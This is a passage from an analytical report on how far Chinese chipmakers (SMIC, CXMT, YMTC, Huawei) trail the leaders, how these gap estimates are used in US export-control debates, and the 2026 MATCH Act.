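CXMT's gap in HBM output can be much larger than a three-year lag suggests. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to assign about 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026. At a yield of 25%, those wafers would produce as many working stacks as SK Hynix could get from about 11,000 at a yield of 70%. SK Hynix would need even fewer wafers in practice, because its denser processes fit more chips on each one. CXMT also has a commercial reason to limit HBM production, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many usable bits, at a better margin.

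Yields can improve without EUV. Zakaria notes that US controls do not cover the bonding machines used for HBM, and expects stacking to improve with time and practice. The shortage of good chips to stack may be harder to fix, since it stems partly from limits on CXMT's equipment, according to Wang and colleagues.

### YMTC and flash memory

YMTC's lag is much smaller. A flash maker deposits hundreds of alternating films on a wafer, etches narrow holes through the entire stack, and lines the holes with material that traps charge. A memory cell forms wherever a hole crosses a conducting layer. Adding layers therefore adds bits without requiring finer printed patterns, and flash makers have managed without EUV. They depend more on equipment that can deposit uniform films and etch very deep, straight holes.

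YMTC makes the memory array on one wafer and the control circuits on another, then bonds the two face to face, a method it calls Xtacking. This protects the control circuits from the heat of making the array and means they take up no room beside it. YMTC has sold these chips since its 64-layer generation of 2019, and Kioxia of Japan later adopted a similar method for its 218-layer chips.

In late 2022 TechInsights found a 232-layer YMTC chip in a retail drive, only months after Micron began shipping its own 232-layer flash. By early 2025 YMTC was selling a chip with 294 layers in total, though some of those do not store data. Samsung and Micron started making chips with about 280 working layers in 2024, and SK Hynix began production at 321 that November. YMTC was therefore around a year behind on layer count, perhaps somewhat more against SK Hynix. This comparison leaves out yield and cost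 and is nearly two years old, so it cannot establish the gap in late 2026.

YMTC's position depends more on etching and deposition machines than on lithography, because those are the machines it needs most to keep adding layers. Zakaria estimates that China can meet about 15% of its needs for advanced etching machines and 5% to 10% of its needs for deposition machines, with both shares growing fast.

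## How the gap figures are used in export-control arguments

US export controls on chipmaking refer to fixed process levels, not to the number of years by which China trails. Under rules of October 2022, suppliers need a licence to send American equipment to a Chinese factory that makes chips at or beyond certain thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists them:

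- logic chips with non-planar transistors at "16nm or 14nm, or below"
- DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less
- flash memory with 128 layers or more

A non-planar transistor stands up from the silicon surface, which gives the gate better control of the current. A laboratory can see this shape under a microscope, so the logic threshold does not depend on the node name alone. The Bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, applies a "presumption of denial" to license applications for factories that Chinese companies own, and decides case by case for factories in China that belong to multinationals.

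The official reasons for the controls concern chip performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) argues that smaller dimensions make chips faster and more efficient, which helps in modelling nuclear explosions and missile flight. But a factory held below a fixed threshold falls further behind as the leaders advance. TSMC began volume production at 16 nm in 2015, so a factory stuck just short of that level would have been at least seven years behind in 2022 and at least eleven in late 2026.

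The Chinese companies have moved past these thresholds. SMIC shipped its first 7 nm-class chips before the rules existed. By their own figures, CXMT has since reached a half-pitch of 11.95 nm and YMTC 294 layers. The thresholds determine which factories need a licence, but they are a poor guide to how far a factory can get with machines it already has or can still obtain.

### Three figures from the policy debate

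The largest figure in common use comes from Christophe Fouquet, chief executive of the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of EUV machines. In December 2024 he told the newspaper NRC that the ban on EUV exports would put China 10 to 15 years behind the West. This forecast depends on the ban and is easiest to understand as an estimate of how long China would need to develop EUV machines like those ASML already sells. It does not measure SMIC's date lag, which is five to six years, or how advanced any Chinese chip on sale is.

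In June 2025 the White House estimated that China was one to two years behind in AI chips, which is a product lag. The estimate also looks too small. According to Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, Huawei's Ascend 950PR, an AI chip that went on sale in early 2026, still trailed Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. That makes the product lag more than three years. Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, was urging the Senate to tighten controls, but anyone can check when the two chips came out.

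Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in the same month that its individual chips were a generation behind American ones. If he meant a generation of Nvidia's AI chips, the gap is about two years, since the A100 appeared in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. SMIC is two or three process-node generations behind TSMC. Ren added that Huawei could make up the difference in computing power by connecting many chips.

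None of the three figures measures current manufacturing, yet all of them appear in arguments about export controls on chipmaking equipment. Supporters of the controls generally claim that they caused China's lag, that the lag will last, and that it limits the country's AI computing.

### Whether controls caused the lag

According to Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, SMIC ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but export controls prevented delivery. Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, told a Senate subcommittee that SMIC had been stuck at 7 nm for years as a result. He thought that with such equipment, Chinese chipmakers might by then have been at or near parity with the leaders.

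The blocked EUV order is good evidence that controls closed the normal route past 7 nm. The claim that SMIC would have reached parity without them is much bolder. SMIC started making 14 nm chips in volume in late 2019, a little over four years after TSMC's 16 nm, so most of today's lag predates any effect of lacking an EUV machine. Access to EUV also does not guarantee rapid progress. Intel could buy the machines freely and still began production of its 5 nm-class process three years after TSMC. The controls have probably stopped SMIC from narrowing the gap and may have added a year or so to it, but how much SMIC would have gained with EUV is unknown.

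Critics reply that controls made China build its own chip industry, and Allen partly agrees. In April 2018 the United States cut off exports to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and Chinese leaders saw this as a turning point. YMTC began replacing its American suppliers in 2019 because it feared controls, although no significant US controls applied to it at the time. The effort occupied more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers.

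But a stronger wish for self-reliance need not produce faster progress. Allen notes that China came to dominate both solar cells and the equipment for making them, without any US export controls. Naura, a leading Chinese maker of equipment for both solar cells and chips, has had far more success with solar, the simpler technology. Allen also notes that foreign toolmakers used to train their Chinese customers, help solve their production problems, and sometimes do contract research for them on advanced processes, but export controls ended much of this help.

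The solar comparison shows that China does not need export controls to spur it on, but solar and chipmaking differ too much for the comparison to rule out that controls prompt extra effort. YMTC's campaign is more direct evidence that they do, though nobody knows what its factories would look like today if it had kept buying American machines.

### Whether the lag will last

SMIC still has ways to make its chips denser without EUV. STEEL Team and colleagues outline two further processes, which they call N+4 and N+5, though SMIC has not announced either.

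| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Height of standard circuits | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Transistor density (MTr/mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |

For N+4, SMIC would run four wires instead of five between the power lines of each standard circuit and place the transistors closer together. At least one more wiring layer would then need quadruple patterning. For N+5, it would move the power lines and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer, which requires thinning the wafer and aligning both sides. The projected densities are calculated from geometry alone (for N+4, 113.4 × (228/198) × (57/54) ≈ 137.8) and include no estimate of yield or of when production could start.

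SMIC's N+4 would match TSMC's N5 of 2020. SMIC took a little over two years to get from N+2 to N+3. If the next step took as long, N+4 would appear in early 2028 with a date lag of nearly eight years. The lag for N+3 was five to six years, so SMIC would have fallen further behind even though it had advanced. STEEL Team and colleagues expect the step to N+4 to take longer.

Huawei has announced a more ambitious target, a density equivalent to the industry's "14A" generation by 2031. It plans to get there by stacking layers of transistors and counting the transistors in every layer against the area of one, as it did for the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei's roadmap reaches 215 MTr/mm² in 2030 and 295 in 2031 on a scale that STEEL Team and colleagues adjusted to the standard density formula. Two complete layers of today's N+3 would give about 227, so Huawei could reach the 2030 figure without a denser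 process. The 2031 figure would take three layers at 98 each or two at about 148.

The same method gives much higher numbers for other companies. STEEL Team and colleagues calculate 460 MTr/mm² for the MI450X, a 2026 AI chip from the American company AMD that stacks one layer of TSMC silicon on another. Stacking can make a chip faster and more efficient, but it does not increase the number of transistors per wafer. A factory short of good wafers has to use at least twice as much silicon for each stacked chip as for a single-layer chip of the same footprint.

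STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC, at the Chinese government's direction, is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Hua Hong group, which makes sanctions on SMIC alone less effective. The licences could considerably raise China's output of 7 nm-class chips without reducing its date lag.

A lasting change in the lag probably depends on Chinese lithography machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese DUV immersion machine, which places water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns than other DUV machines can. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. TSMC first used EUV in volume in 2019,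 so success in 2030 would come eleven years later, within Fouquet's range. Even after printing a working chip, the prototype would need more development before such a machine could run continuously in a factory.

### Whether the lag limits AI computing

An older process limits AI computing because each chip does less work for the power it uses, and because low yields on large chips reduce the number a factory can deliver. Jeffrey Kessler, testifying to Congress in June 2025 as head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. This estimate is an upper limit on output and cannot be converted into a number of years behind the leading chipmakers.

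For 2026, Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. That would be 0.9% to 2.3% of the figure for the United States, which is 6.89 million. The estimate uses a different unit from Kessler's numbers, which is why it may look lower. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, so the estimate equals very roughly 300,000 to 1.3 million Ascend chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main Ascend model in 2026, which falls inside that range. Huawei's output could therefore triple in a year and still be a very small fraction of Nvidia's.

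Ren's answer was to use more chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows that this works for a single installation. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it delivered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable system, using five times as many chips and nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, and this approach needs more of them for the same result. Advanced packaging doesn't remove the shortage either, since it requires good silicon and, for AI chips, HBM, which CXMT can barely make.

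The manufacturing lag therefore limits the computing power that China can build for itself, but it is a poorer guide to how much China has. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a median of about 660,000. Feith equates the median with a third of China's total. Chinese companies also rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Allen quotes the head of the AI company DeepSeek as complaining in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was describing controls on finished chips, which would hurt less if smuggling grew, whatever process SMIC was using.

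Not every use needs the best chips. STEEL Team and colleagues argue that Chinese chips could matter strategically once they are good enough for phones, networks and running trained AI models.

### The same gap, opposite policies

People who agree on the size of the gap can draw opposite conclusions. In the testimony where he gave his low production estimate, Kessler also warned that China was catching up quickly and that Americans should not feel secure. On that view, a small or shrinking gap calls for tighter controls. Others take a small gap as evidence that controls have failed, and argue that the United States might as well sell its chips and keep the revenue from going to Huawei. US policy has moved in both directions. The administration blocked Nvidia's H20 chip from China in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the stronger H200 in December.

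A large gap is also used to argue both for and against further controls. Feith treats Huawei's growing distance from Nvidia as a sign that controls are working and asks Congress for more of them. Fouquet's estimate of 10 to 15 years suggests that the EUV ban already achieves most of what the controls are meant to do, which makes further limits on DUV machines harder to justify. ASML sells those machines, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

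Each of these arguments needs an estimate of what a policy would change, such as how much longer the lag would be with a new restriction than without it. The present lag cannot provide that estimate, even if everyone measures it the same way.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in April 2026, would extend controls to equipment that China can still buy. The House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) starts from the premise that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and their production. The original version would have stopped sales and servicing of "chokepoint" equipment, including DUV immersion machines, anywhere in China, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is one of its sponsors. It also covered every factory run by SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei, CXMT and YMTC. Allies would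 have 150 days to adopt matching rules. After that, Washington would apply its own controls to foreign machines that contain American technology.

Negotiators later weakened the bill. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a narrower version that kept the countrywide restriction on DUV immersion machines. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another change replaced the ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement for US permission.

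In early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it, with two bills on AI chips, to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that if the act passes, no later president could undo these controls alone. That would be a considerable change after the reversals over the H20.

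The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill disproportionate and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The Netherlands is willing to cooperate with Washington on chips, and joined a US-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains in June, the same week it lobbied against the bill (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). But China is expected to provide about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, partly from servicing.

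The two restrictions would affect SMIC at different speeds. SMIC could keep making N+3 chips on its existing DUV machines, so a ban on sales would mainly slow its expansion. The ban would also make N+4 harder to produce in quantity, because it needs extra patterning steps. Refusing to service the machines would threaten current output as they wore out or drifted out of alignment. The severity would depend on how many licences Washington granted and how well Chinese engineers could maintain the machines themselves.

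ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster, Stanciuc reports. The sponsors assume that China cannot yet make these machines. Both could be right, since a ban might do serious damage for several years and also end China's need for ASML sooner. The outcome depends largely on how soon a Chinese DUV immersion machine can run reliably in a factory, and there is little public evidence on that.
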